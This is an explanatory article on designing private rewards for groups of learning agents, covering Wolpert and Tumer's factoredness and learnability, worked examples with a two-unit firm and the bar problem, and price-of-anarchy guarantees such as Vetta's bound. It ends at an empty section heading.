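# Factoredness and learnability: the trade-off in designing rewards for groups of agents

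## What is the problem of rewarding a group of agents?

Designing rewards for groups of agents is a problem in multi-agent learning, the part of machine learning that deals with several learners acting in the same environment. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions and adjusts its choices to the reward it receives. It can be a program that routes data through a network, the controller of one satellite among many, or in some applications a person or a department. The agents act and learn separately, but the designer cares about what they achieve together and scores it with a function called the global objective, or G. The designer cannot dictate the agents' actions but can set each agent's private reward, the quantity that agent tries to increase. The problem is to choose the private rewards so that G is high when every agent pursues its own reward.

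The researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer named two properties that a private reward needs for this. It should be factored, meaning a change in the agent's move raises the reward exactly when it raises G, and learnable, meaning the agent can detect how its own moves affect its reward. It is easy to give a reward either property alone but hard to give it both, and Wolpert and Tumer looked for private rewards that are factored yet far easier to learn from than G.

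*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) lists systems that raise the problem, including constellations of communication satellites, data networks, power grids, large chemical plants and groups of planetary exploration vehicles. For the vehicles, G might measure the quality of the scientific data they collect together. Such systems often cannot use a central controller. There may be no channel for instructing each part, the controller may lack the computing power, or nobody may know what algorithm it should run.

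A single learning program that controls every agent has too many combinations of moves to explore. A hundred agents with two options each have 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, and no learner can try more than a tiny fraction of them. In 1999, engineers usually modeled the whole system in detail and tuned the interactions by hand instead. Wolpert and Tumer thought this laborious and fragile, since a small error in the model could spoil the result. Training one learner on a simulation and then copying the results to the parts has the same weakness. Splitting the job among many small learners avoids both difficulties, because each explores only its own few options, but each learner then needs a reward.

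### A firm with two units

Suppose a firm has two units, A and B, and each must choose a data format, 0 or 1. A earns 2 with format 0 and 3 with format 1. B earns 3 with format 0 and 1 with format 1. If the formats match, the firm earns 5 more, perhaps because the units can share records. G is the firm's total earnings.

| A's format, B's format | A earns | B earns | Gain from matching | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
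| (0,0) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| (1,1) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| (1,0) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| (0,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Each row is a joint move, which is one choice by every agent. The best joint move for the firm is (0,0), but which format A should use depends on B's choice. If B uses 0, the firm does better when A also uses 0 (10 against 6), and if B uses 1, the firm does better when A uses 1 (9 against 3). This dependence of one agent's best move on what the others do is called coupling. Without the gain from matching, there would be no coupling, and the firm could let each unit maximize its own earnings. A would use 1 and B would use 0, giving the highest available total of 6. With the gain, the same choices earn the firm 4 less than (0,0).

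To predict what self-interested agents will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a joint move from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its move alone. The equilibria depend on the private rewards, so the designer can influence what the agents do by choosing those rewards. If each unit's reward is its own earnings, A does better with format 1 whatever B does, and B does better with format 0 whatever A does. The only equilibrium is (1,0), where each unit earns as much as it can and the firm gets 6.

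If both units receive G instead, (0,0) is an equilibrium, but so is (1,1). At (1,1), A would lower the total from 9 to 3 by switching alone, and B would lower it to 6. An equilibrium need not be the best joint move, even when both units receive the same reward, because it only means that neither can do better by switching alone.

### Learning from reward

The units could find all this by reading the table, but the agents Wolpert and Tumer had in mind have no such table. They use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have brought high numbers.

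A simple version appears in simulations by Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. Each agent there picks one of seven nights on which to visit a bar. It keeps seven running estimates, one for the reward of each night, and after every visit it moves the estimate for that night part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

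new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

The agent makes its next choice at random, but is more likely to choose nights with higher estimates. The randomness shrinks over time, so the agent moves from exploring to repeating what has worked. It never learns what the other agents chose or why a reward was high or low.

Learning of this kind is harder in a group than alone. Most machine learning assumes that the thing to learn stays fixed. Vidal points out in *Learning in Multiagent Systems* that in a group it changes, because the other agents are learning too. The two units show how this can matter. Suppose both receive G and B is still choosing between the formats at random, with equal odds. A then gets 10 or 3 with format 0, an average of 6.5, and 6 or 9 with format 1, an average of 7.5, so A's experience favours format 1. If B meanwhile settles on format 0, which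 is the better choice for B while A is undecided, A's best move changes to format 0 and the firm ends up at 10. If A settles on format 1 first, B's best move changes to format 1 and the pair ends up at (1,1) with 9. The same rewards can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on which unit settles first.

### Where the question arose

The question in this form comes from NASA's Ames Research Center, which Wolpert joined in May 1997. *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), a draft from April of that year, set out the research programme. Wolpert and Tumer called both the programme and the systems it studied COIN, for COllective INtelligence. A COIN system is a large collection of learning agents with little or no central communication or control, together with a function that rates the behaviour of the whole. They called this function, G in the present notation,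 the world utility. The first conference papers came out the same year, workshops followed from 2001 to 2003, and Tumer and Wolpert edited a book on the subject in 2004.

Wolpert and Tumer wanted to start from a desired behaviour of the whole system and work back to the rewards that would bring it about, which they described as inverse game theory. Most sciences of distributed systems, such as ecology and economics, work in the other direction, from how the parts behave to what the whole will do. Wolpert and Tumer worried repeatedly that the agents would work at cross-purposes, each earning a high reward while the performance of the whole system, G, suffered.

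Wolpert, Tumer and Frank ran early simulations of two small data networks in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*. G was the total delay of all traffic, so lower was better. When every router sent its own traffic by the quickest path, the result was about 12.5 percent worse than the optimum. The routers had full information about recent loads across the network, so the loss came from each router minimizing the delay of its own traffic instead of the total.

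Simulations of the bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur devised, give a more drastic and less obvious case. An evening at the bar is dull with too few visitors and unpleasant with too many. In one version by Wolpert and colleagues, 168 agents choose among seven nights, but only one night counts towards G. If x agents attend on that night, it contributes 7x·exp(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors. A natural-looking private reward divides this total equally among those who came, so each gets 7·exp(−x/6). This is small when the bar is full, but it is always more than the zero an agent would get on any other night, so every agent has a reason to come. G got worse as the agents learned this, and with all 168 present it is practically zero.

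This is a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible use of a shared resource ruins it for everyone. An agent's equal share depends on more than its own results, since it falls as others arrive. Rewarding agents with these shares leads them to work against G, even though the shares add up exactly to G, because an agent that joins the crowd collects a share and leaves most of the damage to the other visitors.

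### The difference from mechanism design

Economists had been working backwards from desired outcomes for decades, in a field called mechanism design. Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* calls it perhaps the closest existing field to their own, but the two start from different difficulties. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) awarded the economics prize for mechanism design, it described that field's difficulty as one of information, which is usually scattered among many people who may use what they know to further their own interests, even though a good decision depends on it.

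In *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, Parkes (2004) describes several users competing for disk space on a server. The operator wants to give the space to the users who value it most, but only the users know how much they value it, and they will exaggerate if asked. So the operator has to set payments that make it in each user's interest to tell the truth. In a sealed-bid auction for a single item, for example, the seller can charge the winner the second-highest bid, and then nobody gains by misstating a valuation.

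Agents in a COIN have no private valuations to hide. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer contrast the designer with an antitrust regulator, who can only add penalties to what companies already want. The designer of artificial agents decides what they want, and so doesn't need auctions or other devices to keep them honest.

Tumer and Wolpert observe that if nothing restricts the private rewards, the designer can set them all equal to G, and the agents' equilibrium will then maximize G. (Strictly, one of their equilibria will, as (1,1) in the firm shows.) But they object that this solution often performs poorly in practice, because real agents have limited powers of reasoning and are not at equilibrium. The mechanism designer typically assumes that participants will play their equilibrium strategies, whereas the COIN designer has to ask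 whether simple learners will ever reach equilibrium, which depends on what they can learn from the rewards they receive.

The two approaches overlap. Parkes combined them by choosing payments that would help simple learning agents find the equilibrium. When the agents are people, as in a company that sets salaries and stock options, the designer loses much of the freedom that distinguishes COINs.

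### Two simple rewards

If a designer can freely choose the agents' rewards, the two most obvious options are a team reward, which gives every agent G, and a local reward, which is based only on each agent's own results.

In a large group with a team reward, the effect of one agent's move on G is lost among the effects of everyone else's moves, so, as Wolpert and Tumer argue, the agent learns badly or not at all. A local reward avoids this problem, since unit A need only try each format once to find that format 1 earns more. But a local reward leaves out what an agent's move does to the others, which is why the firm gets 6 when it could have had 10.

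## How are factoredness and learnability measured?

A private reward and G can be on different scales, so comparing their raw values means little. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), compare ranks instead. They hold the other agents' moves fixed and calculate what share of an agent's possible moves would have done no better than the one it made. They call this share the agent's intelligence. An agent whose move does at least as well as six tenths of its possible moves has an intelligence of 0.6.

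Despite its name, an agent's "intelligence" score rates only the move it made. Wolpert (2003) notes in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* that an agent gets full credit for a good move made by luck.

An agent's intelligence for its private reward can differ from its intelligence for G. Local rewards lead the firm's two units to (1,0). There, A is already using the format that earns it more, so its intelligence for its own earnings is 1. But G would rise if A switched. Of A's two formats, only its current one does no better for G, so A's intelligence for G is 1/2, the lowest score possible with two moves. B also scores 1 for its own earnings and 1/2 for G.

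When every agent has an intelligence of 1 for its private reward, the joint move is a Nash equilibrium. When every agent has an intelligence of 1 for G, no agent can raise G by changing only its own move, though another joint move may give a higher G, as is the case at (1,1).

### The central equation

Let s stand for everything the designer sets, including the private rewards. Let N_g be the list of the agents' intelligences for their private rewards, and N_G the list of their intelligences for G. Wolpert and Tumer build their theory on what they call the central equation. For agents with a finite number of moves it reads

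P(G | s) = Σ P(G | N_G, s) × P(N_G | N_g, s) × P(N_g | s)

Here P(a | b) is the probability of a given b, and the sum runs over all possible values of N_g and N_G. The left side is the probability of each value of G under a given design, which is what the designer cares about. The three factors on the right are easiest to read from last to first.

- P(N_g | s) describes how well the agents do by their own private rewards. Learnability enters here, because an agent that cannot tell how its moves affect its reward will seldom find a good one.
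- P(N_G | N_g, s) describes whether agents that do well by their private rewards also do well by G. This is where alignment enters.
- P(G | N_G, s) describes how high G is once the agents' moves rank well for G. It is poor when the group tends to get stuck at joint moves like (1,1), which no agent can improve alone.

Wolpert links these factors to machine learning, economics and search, in that order. The equation follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for every group and every design and predicts nothing by itself. It is useful because it separates three ways a design can fail.

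In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared a team reward with a difference reward, which subtracts from G a term that the agent's own move cannot change. Both rewards are factored, but the difference reward is easier to learn from. Twenty agents each placed one item in a bin, and the group had to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. After 200 steps, the agents were using 7.84 bins on average with the team reward and 3.52 with the difference reward.

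The researchers then added simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse joint move to escape a dead end. With annealing, agents given the difference reward got down to 3.32 bins, while agents given the team reward stayed at 7.84. Annealing without learning agents reached 6.00. On this problem, most of the gain came from learnability, and better search did not help agents that could not learn from their reward.

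### Factored rewards

The surest way to get alignment is to choose private rewards for which N_g and N_G are equal at every joint move. Wolpert and Tumer call such a system factored. Wolpert proves that this is the same as a simpler condition, which doesn't mention intelligence. Take any two joint moves z′ and z″ that differ only in what one agent does. The agent's private reward g is factored if

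sgn[g(z′) − g(z″)] = sgn[G(z′) − G(z″)]

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The reward and G must rise together, fall together or stay the same together.

Wolpert also works out which rewards pass this test. When the other agents' moves are held fixed, g must be a strictly increasing function of G, but the function can be different for different moves by the others. G itself passes, and so do 2G and G minus any amount that depends only on the other agents. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) apply the condition in *COSAC* to teams of language models that act one after another and share a single reward.

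Wolpert and Tumer's earlier work used a slightly weaker test, which compared each alternative only with the agent's current move and not with the other alternatives. With two formats this makes no difference, but suppose there are three, and that G ranks them 0, 1, 2 from worst to best while the private reward ranks them 0, 2, 1. If the agent now uses format 0, switching to either of the others raises both G and the private reward, so the reward passes the test. But the agent will settle on format 1, even though format 2 is better for the group. To detect this, a designer has to repeat the comparison with each possible move as the current one.

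With factored rewards, the Nash equilibria are exactly the joint moves from which no single agent can raise G. Factoredness also helps before the agents reach equilibrium, because any change in one agent's move that raises its own reward also raises G. But Wolpert points out that such a change can still lower the other agents' rewards.

### Opacity and the signal-to-noise ratio

Wolpert and Tumer first measured the inverse of learnability, which they called opacity. It compares how much an agent's private reward changes in two cases, both starting from a joint move z and using an alternative z′. In the first, everyone else switches to their moves in z′ and the agent keeps its own. In the second, only the agent switches. Opacity is the first change divided by the second, averaged over the alternatives and weighted by how likely they are. It is zero when the other agents have no effect on the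 reward, and large when their effect is much larger than the agent's own.

Suppose both units receive G and the firm is at (0,0). A switch by B changes G by 7 and a switch by A changes it by 4, so the ratio for A is 7/4. If A instead receives its own earnings, B has no effect on them, so the ratio is zero.

Wolpert and Tumer proved that an agent's expected opacity limits how close its expected intelligence can come to 1. Low opacity raises this upper bound but does not ensure that the agent gets near it. They add that in practice the bound is usually tight.

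By 2003 they had replaced opacity with a measure closer to ordinary statistics, and called it learnability. Take two moves that an agent might choose between. Simplified a little, the measure is

learnability = |average reward from one move − average reward from the other| ÷ √(variance of the reward while the agent's move stays the same)

The top is the signal, the difference that the agent's choice makes. The bottom is the noise, the variation that comes from everything else. (The variance is itself an average over the agent's moves.)

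When both units receive G and B chooses at random with equal odds, A's average rewards are 6.5 and 7.5, and the difference of 1 is the signal. The variance is 12.25 with format 0 and 2.25 with format 1. Dividing the signal by the square root of the average variance, about 2.7, gives a learnability of about 0.37. A's own earnings are always 2 with one format and always 3 with the other, so they have no variance and their learnability is infinite.

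The team reward's learnability depends heavily on what B does. If B uses format 0 six times in ten, both of A's formats average 7.2 and the learnability is zero. If B always uses the same format, the variance disappears and the team reward becomes infinitely learnable too. A reward's learnability in this sense is therefore defined only for a given behavior of the other agents.

Multiplying a reward by a constant scales the signal and the noise equally, so their ratio stays the same, but it can still change what an agent does. In the bar problem, for example, larger rewards make agents favour the best-looking night more strongly. Wolpert's result that higher learnability leads to higher expected intelligence therefore assumes that the designer also scales the reward suitably. He adds that a more learnable reward works over a wider range of scales. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination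 of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert similarly say that a better ratio helps as long as it does not come from a weaker signal.

Deshmukh and colleagues have revived the word opacity for a simpler measure, the variance of an agent's reward over its teammates' actions while its own action stays the same. This measures noise but not signal, so on its own it would rate a constant reward, which has no variance, as ideal. The researchers avoid this problem because they compare only rewards made by subtracting from the team reward an amount that the agent's own action does not affect. This subtraction preserves the differences in reward between the agent's actions, so the candidates all have the same signal and can differ only in noise.

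### Agogino and Tumer's formulas

Wolpert called factoredness "simply a bit", meaning that a system either has it or lacks it. A designer comparing several imperfect rewards needs a finer measure, and Wolpert sketched three in a footnote. If all four of the firm's joint moves count equally, these measures give very different results for A's local reward.

One of Wolpert's grades is 1 minus the average squared gap between A's intelligence for G and its intelligence for its own earnings. The gap is +1/2 at (0,0), −1/2 at (1,0) and zero at the other two joint moves, so this grade is 7/8. Another grade is the plain average of the gap, where 0 means perfectly factored. It is exactly 0 here because the positive and negative gaps cancel. They cancel for any reward without ties if all moves count equally, because the average rank is the same whatever the order. This grade is therefore informative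 only if the designer gives more weight to the joint moves that the agents actually make. With all the weight on (1,0), where local rewards lead the agents, it is −1/2.

Wolpert's remaining grade is the probability that a random change in the agent's move shifts its reward and G in the same direction. For A's local reward this is 1/2. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, use a measure of this kind, the degree of factoredness. For agent i at joint move z it is

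F = Σ u[(g(z) − g(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′))] ÷ Σ 1

The sums run over alternatives z′ that differ from z only in what agent i does, and g is the agent's private reward. The product in the square brackets is positive when g and G change in the same direction, and the step function u is 1 when that product is positive and 0 otherwise. F is therefore the share of comparisons in which g and G agree. Averaging F over many joint moves gives a score for the reward as a whole.

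Their measure of learnability is a ratio of two changes:

L = |g(z) − g(z with agent i's move taken from z′)| ÷ |g(z) − g(z with everyone else's moves taken from z′)|

Here z′ is an alternative in which the other agents' moves may also differ. The numerator is the change in reward that the agent causes, and the denominator is the change that all the other agents cause. Averaging the ratio over alternatives gives the learnability at z. This formalizes what Tumer and Wolpert described loosely in their survey, and for a single alternative it is the reciprocal of the opacity ratio. In another paper from the same year, Agogino and Tumer (2008) measure the same two properties under the names alignment and sensitivity.

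Neither formula involves a learning algorithm, so a designer can score a reward before any agent starts learning. Agogino and Tumer tested the approach on simulated rovers.

The firm is small enough to work through completely. The table gives A's side of it.

| A's format, B's format | Does A's local reward agree with G about switching? | Change in G if A switches | Change in G if B switches | Learnability of the team reward for A |
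|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | No | 4 | 7 | 4/7 |
| (1,1) | Yes | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| (1,0) | No | 4 | 3 | 4/3 |
| (0,1) | Yes | 6 | 7 | 6/7 |

A's local reward is always higher when A uses format 1. G is higher when A uses format 1 only if B uses it too, so the local reward agrees with G in one of two cases and has a degree of factoredness of 1/2. Its learnability is infinite, because A's own earnings change by 1 when A switches and do not change when B does. The team reward is G itself, so its degree of factoredness is 1, but its learnability is finite, ranging from 4/7 at (0,0) to 2 at (1,1). Tumer and Wolpert state that in general no group can be factored and have infinite learnability for all its agents.

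### Where the numbers mislead

The degree of factoredness measures how often an agent's reward and G agree, but not how much is at stake in each comparison. Suppose an agent has 100 moves and its reward rises steadily from move 1 to move 100. G also rises from move 1 to move 99, but move 100 is disastrous for the group. Of the 4,950 pairs of moves, the reward ranks only the 99 that include move 100 wrongly, so its degree of factoredness is 0.98. Yet an agent that learns perfectly will choose move 100. If the reward instead put the best move on top but ranked the other 99 in exactly the wrong order, its degree of factoredness would be 0.02, and an agent that learns perfectly would choose the best move for the group. For a capable learner, the top of the ranking matters far more than the rest, but the measure gives it no extra weight.

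A perfectly factored reward can still mislead a learning agent if the reward's size depends on what other agents do. Suppose A receives the firm's total, multiplied by ten whenever B uses format 1. The reward is factored because the multiplier does not depend on A's move. If B uses format 0 four times in five, the firm averages 8.6 when A uses format 0 and 6.6 when A uses format 1, but A's reward averages 14 with format 0 and 22.8 with format 1. An agent that learns from averages will choose format 1 and cost the firm money. Factoredness compares an agent's moves with the others' moves fixed, but a learning agent combines rewards it received while the others' moves varied. A difference reward avoids this problem because it subtracts a term that A cannot influence, which leaves the gap between A's two averages unchanged.

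Ties can distort the measured degree of factoredness. In the version of the bar problem where only one night in seven counts towards G, moving an agent between any two of the other six nights leaves G unchanged, so G is tied for 15 of the 21 pairs of nights. Agogino and Tumer's step function scores a tie the same as a disagreement, so it would give the team reward, which is G itself, a degree of factoredness of only 6/21, or about 0.29. Counting every tie as an agreement would also be wrong, because a reward that never changes would then score 1. Wolpert's condition on signs handles both cases correctly because it accepts a tie in the reward only where G is also tied.

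Measuring intelligence also requires a convention for ties. Wolpert and Tumer count ties in the agent's favour, so the better of two moves scores 1. Wolpert allows ties to be counted against the agent instead, in which case the better move scores 1/2, because it beats the other move but only ties with itself.

Learnability can also overstate how easy a reward is to learn from. The denominator of Agogino and Tumer's ratio includes only the effect of the other agents' actions. If A's earnings also vary with the market, the ratio for A's local reward is still infinite, even though the market adds a good deal of noise to that reward. Wolpert's version divides by the variance from all sources, so market noise would lower it.

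Averaging the ratios creates another distortion. Over the four joint moves, the learnability of the team reward averages 1.19 for A and 1.04 for B, even though B's ratio at each joint move is the reciprocal of A's. Together, these averages would mean that each unit affects G more than the other does, which is impossible. Dividing the average change that A causes by the average change that B causes gives 5 ÷ 5, or 1 for both.

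Most real problems have too many joint moves to check, so a designer has to sample them, and the measured factoredness and learnability both depend on the sample. At (0,1), the worst joint move for the firm, either unit would raise both its local reward and G by switching, so both local rewards have a degree of factoredness of 1. At (1,0), a switch by either unit would move its local reward and G in opposite directions, so the degree is 0 for both. A sample spread evenly over the four joint moves gives 1/2 for each unit. But units that follow their local rewards leave (0,1) and settle at (1,0), the only joint move where the degree is 0 for both.

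## Can a reward be fully factored and fully learnable?

Usually not, and the two definitions are enough to show why. For a reward to be infinitely learnable however the other agents behave, it must depend on the agent's own move alone, so it ranks that agent's moves in one fixed order. A factored reward must rank them as G does. Let a and a′ be two moves of one agent, let b stand for everyone else's moves, and let h be a reward that depends only on the agent's own move. Then h is factored if

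sgn[h(a) − h(a′)] = sgn[G(a, b) − G(a′, b)] for every a, a′ and b

The left side does not contain b, so the right side must be the same for every b. A reward can therefore have both properties only if G's ranking of the agent's moves does not depend on the others' moves. Conversely, if the ranking never changes, the designer can fix the others' moves at any b₀ and use h(a) = G(a, b₀), which is both factored and infinitely learnable.

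In the firm with two units, the ranking does change, because A's better format is always the one that B uses. A reward that depends only on A's format and favours one format is wrong when B uses the other. If it treats the formats alike, it is wrong whichever one B uses. So no reward based on A's move alone can be factored.

### A ceiling on learnability

Wolpert proves the incompatibility with a similar case, in which an agent has two moves and which one is better depends on what the other agents do. This kind of case also shows how learnable a factored reward can be. Suppose B uses each format half the time. Let p be how much higher A's reward is for format 0 than for format 1 when B uses format 0, and let q be how much higher it is for format 1 than for format 0 when B uses format 1. Both are positive if the reward is factored.

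A's average rewards from the two formats differ by only |p − q|/2, because the two preferences partly cancel. But a switch by B has to reverse A's preference, so it must change A's rewards from the two formats by at least p + q in total. This puts the noise at (p + q)/4 or more, and so

learnability ≤ 2|p − q| ÷ (p + q)

which is always less than 2. For the team reward, p is 4 and q is 6, so the ceiling is 0.4. The team reward's actual learnability, 0.37, is already close to it. Subtracting a term that depends only on B's format leaves p and q unchanged, so no difference reward can exceed 0.4 here either. In a firm with only two units, there is little noise from others to remove.

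Multiplying A's reward by ten whenever B uses format 1 would raise the ceiling to 1.75. But when B used format 0 four times in five, the same multiplier led A to the wrong format, so the extra learnability can be harmful.

### Coupling as the cause

A reward can be both factored and infinitely learnable even when the units affect each other's results. Let the gain from matching formats be m instead of 5. If B uses format 0, G is 5 + m when A uses 0 and 6 when A uses 1. If B uses format 1, G is 3 when A uses 0 and 4 + m when A uses 1. When m is below 1, G is higher if A uses format 1, whichever format B uses, and A's own earnings are a factored and infinitely learnable reward. When m is above 1, A's better format depends on B's.

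B's better format depends on A's only when m exceeds 2. When m is between 1 and 2, B's local reward is therefore still fully factored and fully learnable, but A needs a reward that takes account of B. If each unit still receives its own earnings, they choose (1,0) and the firm gets 6, which is m − 1 less than the maximum.

When m is zero, G is a sum of separate results, and local rewards are factored and infinitely learnable for every agent. Local rewards can also have both properties when G is not a sum. Suppose two stages of a production line each pass on either 80 or 90 percent of their parts in good condition, and G is the share that survives both. Raising one stage's yield increases G more when the other stage's yield is high, but it always increases G, so each stage's own yield is a factored and infinitely learnable reward.

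With more than two moves, factoredness can fail even without coupling. The same move may always be best for G while the ranking of the other moves changes. No reward based on the agent's move alone would then be factored, although one that ranked the best move first would be good enough for an agent that learns perfectly.

### Stable but inferior joint moves

If coupling forces the designer to choose between factoredness and learnability, there is a good reason to choose a factored reward. It always makes the joint move with the highest G an equilibrium, since no agent can improve on it. But other joint moves may be equilibria too. In the firm, for example, (1,1) is an equilibrium that earns 9 instead of 10.

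Coupling causes this problem as well. If no agent's best move depended on the others' moves, the agents could switch to their best moves one at a time from any starting point without lowering G, and they would end at the highest G available. In the firm, (1,1) becomes stable only once m exceeds 2, when each unit's better format depends on the other's. Wolpert compares such points to frustration in spin glasses, physical systems of many interacting magnetic elements. In a frustrated state, each element is in its best state given the others, but the system is only at a local optimum.

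The definition of factoredness does not limit how bad a stable joint move can be. If a firm earned 1,000 when both units used format 0, 1 when both used format 1, and nothing otherwise, the units could still get stuck on format 1. Guaranteeing such a limit therefore requires further assumptions about G.

Game theorists usually express such guarantees as ratios. The price of anarchy is the value of G at the worst equilibrium divided by its highest possible value, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Higher values are better for both. Under the team reward, the original firm has a price of anarchy of 0.9 and a price of stability of 1. Under local rewards both are 0.6, because (1,0) is the only equilibrium. Adding or subtracting a constant from G changes these ratios. For example, fixed costs of 8 would lower the team reward's price of anarchy to 1/2 without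 giving either unit a reason to act differently.

### Vetta's guarantee

The best-known bound comes from Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, set out its conditions. Two of them concern the private rewards:

- Each agent's reward is at least its marginal contribution, the amount by which G would fall if the agent dropped out.
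- The rewards add up to no more than G.

The other two conditions are that G is submodular, meaning the amount an action adds to G never grows as other agents do more, and nondecreasing, meaning extra actions never lower G. Under these four conditions, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest possible G.

The proof starts from an equilibrium and has each agent also carry out its part of the best joint move. Since extra actions never lower G, the combination is worth at least as much as the best joint move. Because of diminishing returns, the added actions raise G by no more than the sum of what each agent would contribute by switching alone to its part of the best joint move. Each contribution is at most the reward the agent would get from switching, which in equilibrium is at most its present reward. The present rewards add up to no more than G at the equilibrium, so the best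 joint move is worth at most twice the equilibrium.

Vetta also proved a sharper version, in which every equilibrium achieves at least 1/(1 + c) of the optimum. Here c is the curvature of G, the largest proportional drop in an agent's contribution from what it adds alone to what it adds on top of everyone else's actions. If no agent's contribution falls by more than a quarter, the guarantee is 80 percent. If contributions do not fall at all, c is zero and every equilibrium is optimal, which fits the earlier result for plain sums.

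If G is submodular and nondecreasing, and is zero when nobody acts, giving every agent exactly its marginal contribution as its reward meets both conditions on rewards. The team reward, which gives every agent G, doesn't meet both, because the rewards of n agents add up to n times G. But the two rewards have the same equilibria, because an agent's marginal contribution is G minus a term that the agent cannot affect. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses this to calculate the team reward's price of anarchy from that of marginal contributions.

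Vetta's conditions do not require factored rewards. The guarantee of one half still holds if an agent receives more than its marginal contribution, but the best joint move may no longer be an equilibrium.

The conditions on G matter more, and two familiar cases violate them. In the bar problem, giving each visitor an equal share meets both conditions on rewards, but G falls when more than six people come, and the agents drive it almost to zero. In the firm, A's use of format 0 adds 2 to G if A is alone and 7 if B is already using it. These are increasing returns, so Vetta's theorem gives no guarantee for the firm. Gains from coordination often have this form, so the theorem is less useful for groups whose main difficulty is coordinating their choices.

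### Better guarantees for covering problems

Later researchers asked whether a designer can guarantee more than half by choosing the rewards with the price of anarchy in mind. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) explains that a designer would settle for a guarantee because finding the joint move with the highest G is intractable, and because the designer may have to commit to a reward rule before knowing the particular problem.

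Much of this work uses the distributed welfare games of Marden and Wierman, in which agents choose among resources and each resource's value determines the rewards of the agents who choose it. If every resource has diminishing returns and extra agents never reduce its value, marginal contributions meet Vetta's conditions in these games too, and every equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum. The exact worst-case fraction may be higher for a given pattern of diminishing returns, and *Distributed control and game design* (2019) shows how to calculate it for n agents from the largest of n numbers.

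Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden study a simple case in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (2017). Each agent chooses one site from its own list, and G is the total value of the sites that at least one agent covers. One of their applications is using drones to watch the edge of a wildfire.

Suppose drone 1 can watch site X, worth 100, or site Y, worth 99, while drone 2 can watch X or site W, worth 1. The best arrangement puts drone 1 on Y and drone 2 on X, for a total of 199. But if drone 1 is on X and drone 2 is on W, the total is 101, and either drone would lower it to 100 by moving alone. Neither drone therefore gains by moving alone under the team reward or marginal contributions, so the drones can stay at barely more than half the optimum. The guarantee of one half cannot be improved for these rewards.

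Ramaswamy and colleagues consider rewards that equal a site's value multiplied by a fraction that depends only on how many agents are there. Marginal contribution gives a lone agent the full value and gives agents who share a site nothing. Martin Gairing found the rule with the best price of anarchy. When at most ten agents can choose the same site, his rule gives a lone agent the full value, each of two agents 41.8 percent and each of three agents 25.4 percent.

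This rule gets the drones unstuck. Drone 2 earns 1 on W but would earn 41.8 by joining drone 1 on X, so it moves, even though the move lowers G. Drone 1 now earns 41.8 on X and would earn 99 on Y, so it moves too, and the total rises to 199.

The same reward for crowding can lower the total in other situations. Suppose both drones can choose between X, worth 100, and another site worth 30. Covering both sites gives the best total, 130. But the drone at the less valuable site would get a higher reward by joining the other at X, which would reduce the total to 100.

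Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable for rules of this kind in which the fraction never rises with the number of agents. Marginal contribution is the only one of these rules that always keeps the best arrangement stable. Any rule that guarantees more than half at the worst equilibrium cannot ensure this stability. By their formula, a designer who wants to guarantee 60 percent at the worst equilibrium can guarantee no more than 75 percent at the best one. The table shows what some rules guarantee when any number of agents can choose a site. The figures for equal shares also follow from their formulas.

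| Reward rule | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.50 | 1 |
| Equal shares of the site's value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gairing's rule | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Switching rule with extra information | 0.63 | 1 |

The figure 0.63 is 1 − 1/e. Gairing's rule guarantees the same share in a harder version of the problem, where each agent chooses a set of sites instead of a single site. No efficient centralized algorithm can guarantee more in that version unless P equals NP, even if all agents choose from the same collection of sets. Leaving the choices to the agents therefore doesn't lower the share the designer can guarantee.

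The switching rule also tells each agent roughly how much the best uncovered site is worth. An agent receives its marginal contribution if the best uncovered site open to it is worth at least as much as any uncovered site on the lists of a wider group of connected agents. Otherwise, its reward follows Gairing's rule. The other rules are therefore limited partly because their rewards can depend on so little information. Extra information alone does not remove this limit, because the team reward depends on every agent's choice and still guarantees only half.

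### Letting agents switch together

Agents can also escape an inferior equilibrium under the team reward if several of them can change their moves at once. In *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (2023), Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues study joint moves that no group of up to k agents can improve. These are ordinary equilibria when k = 1, and only the best joint moves when k is the number of agents. The worst-case guarantee on the team reward never gets worse as k rises. In the firm, k = 2 is enough to rule out (1,1), because the two units can move to (0,0) together.

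Fixed groups also help. Liu and colleagues show that Vetta's curvature bound tightens when the agents are divided into separate groups and each group chooses its moves jointly. If all agents have the same options, the improved bound depends on the size of the smallest group.

Joint switching needs communication, which Wolpert and Tumer assumed would be scarce, and it takes more computation. In the procedure Ferguson and colleagues analyze, each group of k agents in turn tries every combination of its members' moves. With 20 agents and two moves each, one round takes 40 evaluations of G when agents switch alone and 9,120 when they switch in threes. These agents can also evaluate G for moves they have not made, which a simple reinforcement learner cannot do.

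## How much does a shared reward slow learning?

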